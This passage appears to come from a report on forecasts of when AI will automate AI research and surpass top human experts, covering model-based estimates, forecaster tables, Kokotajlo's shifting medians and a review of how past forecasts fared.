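| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

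Most of the methods use evidence from one company over a short period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date also comes from simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and it moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. The group looked for errors that could explain the low probability but reached no strong conclusion.

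The 1.7 figure is uncertain because it relies on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli's lower estimate would put it below about 1.4, and slower simulations would then match it.

Every method in the table gives a date for automating AI research. The estimated 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 also depends on a judgement about how quickly skill at research turns into skill at everything else.

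### Data from outside AI research

Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment contains no evidence about that judgement. People who think AGI is far off often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back afterwards. Faster research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds about the shortage.

The forecast for any deadline is a product of two chances:

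P(top-expert-dominating AI) = P(superhuman AI researcher in time) × P(the rest follows in time)

Suppose METR's evidence doubles the first chance from 30% to 60%. A forecaster who puts the second at 80% should raise the overall forecast from 24% to 48%, while one who puts it at 10% should go only from 3% to 6%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between their forecasts has grown from 21 to 42 percentage points.

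Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in hard-to-measure tasks plausible but does not claim to have shown it exists. Kokotajlo expects the bottleneck to be brief, because automated researchers would soon build AI that learns quickly from all sorts of experience. Evidence that could settle this would have to come from other work, such as how many examples a model needs to learn a hospital job once it has become much better at AI research.

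*AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), presents a variant of the AI Futures Project's model that separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones, which developers can check fairly easily. The second is knowing whether a better score reflects something of real value, which may require testing in the world. If both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes for research taste, the variant predicts top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the predicted date moves to February 2029.

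A sixfold slowdown in one skill adds only 20 months, because other research keeps accelerating. However, the sixfold figure is an assumption, and the variant does not simulate data gathering in each occupation. If deployment throughout the economy is the only source of the relevant data, as Reed argues, the delay could be longer.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The main current forecasts refer to several different milestones.

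| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel, November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Legg, November | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |

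In the debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo called it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 also possible. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate a great deal after that, and this acceleration is Erdil's main point of disagreement. Even if AI can do all the research, Erdil sees too little evidence that the feedback loop would improve efficiency by many factors of ten before it stalled, given a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data.

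In early 2026, Patel would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress on tasks that a computer can check changed that view. Patel now forecasts that AI will match the best experts in every field in 2030, but thinks this could happen as early as 2027. Mowshowitz, who is a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

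Since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He originally reached that date by comparing the growth of computing power with the computing power of the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the same kind of comparison much later and were far more pessimistic, so the brain is evidently a loose guide to when AGI will arrive. In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg had provisionally raised his figure to 65%.

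Hassabis told interviewers "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He has proposed a demanding test for AGI, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. More records of ordinary work would not help an AI pass, so the test is much more relevant to missing algorithms than to missing data.

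### How Kokotajlo's forecast has moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions since 2024, and the milestone has changed along with the date.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
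| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The change from 2027 to 2028 came before the group published *AI 2027*, its best-known work, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe an intelligence explosion in 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year. Their medians were somewhat later because they thought a long delay was more likely than an equally large surprise in the other direction.

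The group's December 2025 forecast gave later dates mostly because the group had corrected its model, not because of bad news about AI. With Lifland's assumptions, the new model put full coding automation about five years later than the old one. Assuming smaller benefits from partly automated research accounted for two of those years. Treating experimental compute as a separate input accounted for about one, a rare measurement of how much a single bottleneck changes a forecast.

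In April 2026 the forecast moved earlier again, with the median for top-expert-dominating AI coming forward by about 18 months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo estimated the length of programming tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. By August Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030.

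Some news reports still give a much older estimate. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, published on 12 October, reports that in January Kokotajlo moved a median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo had already updated that forecast in April and August, and updated it again four weeks after the article appeared.

The group also checks its dates against the scenario's predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August they had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

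Nearly all the evidence behind these revisions is about programming and AI research. It has little bearing on how long AI would need to learn other occupations, so forecasters can revise often without learning much about that stage.

### How forecasters did over 18 months

Forecasters have generally underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with events over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

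| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
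| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers who made the mathematics forecast in December 2024 had all published at leading AI conferences, yet they were wrong by about 28 years. Todd did little better. He put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new insight. People who now expect a similar gap between solving set tasks and doing original AI research should take that error seriously.

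Todd attributes many of the slow forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and most of these guesses were too low because the faster trend continued. Since the misses share a cause, they are weaker evidence of a general bias than as many unrelated misses would be. Todd also misjudged progress at low scores. On a test where scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller.

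Forecasters have not underestimated everything about AI. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

It is also weak evidence about physical work. AI beat forecasts by the most in mathematics and programming, where it can practise on a computer and get its answers checked at once. Forecasts about self-driving cars and radiologists' jobs mostly predicted change too early. It would therefore be a mistake to bring a forecast for medicines or factories forward by several years because AI proved theorems sooner than expected. Patel's debate produced one prediction about physical work that people can soon check. Erdil, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple chores,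 such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
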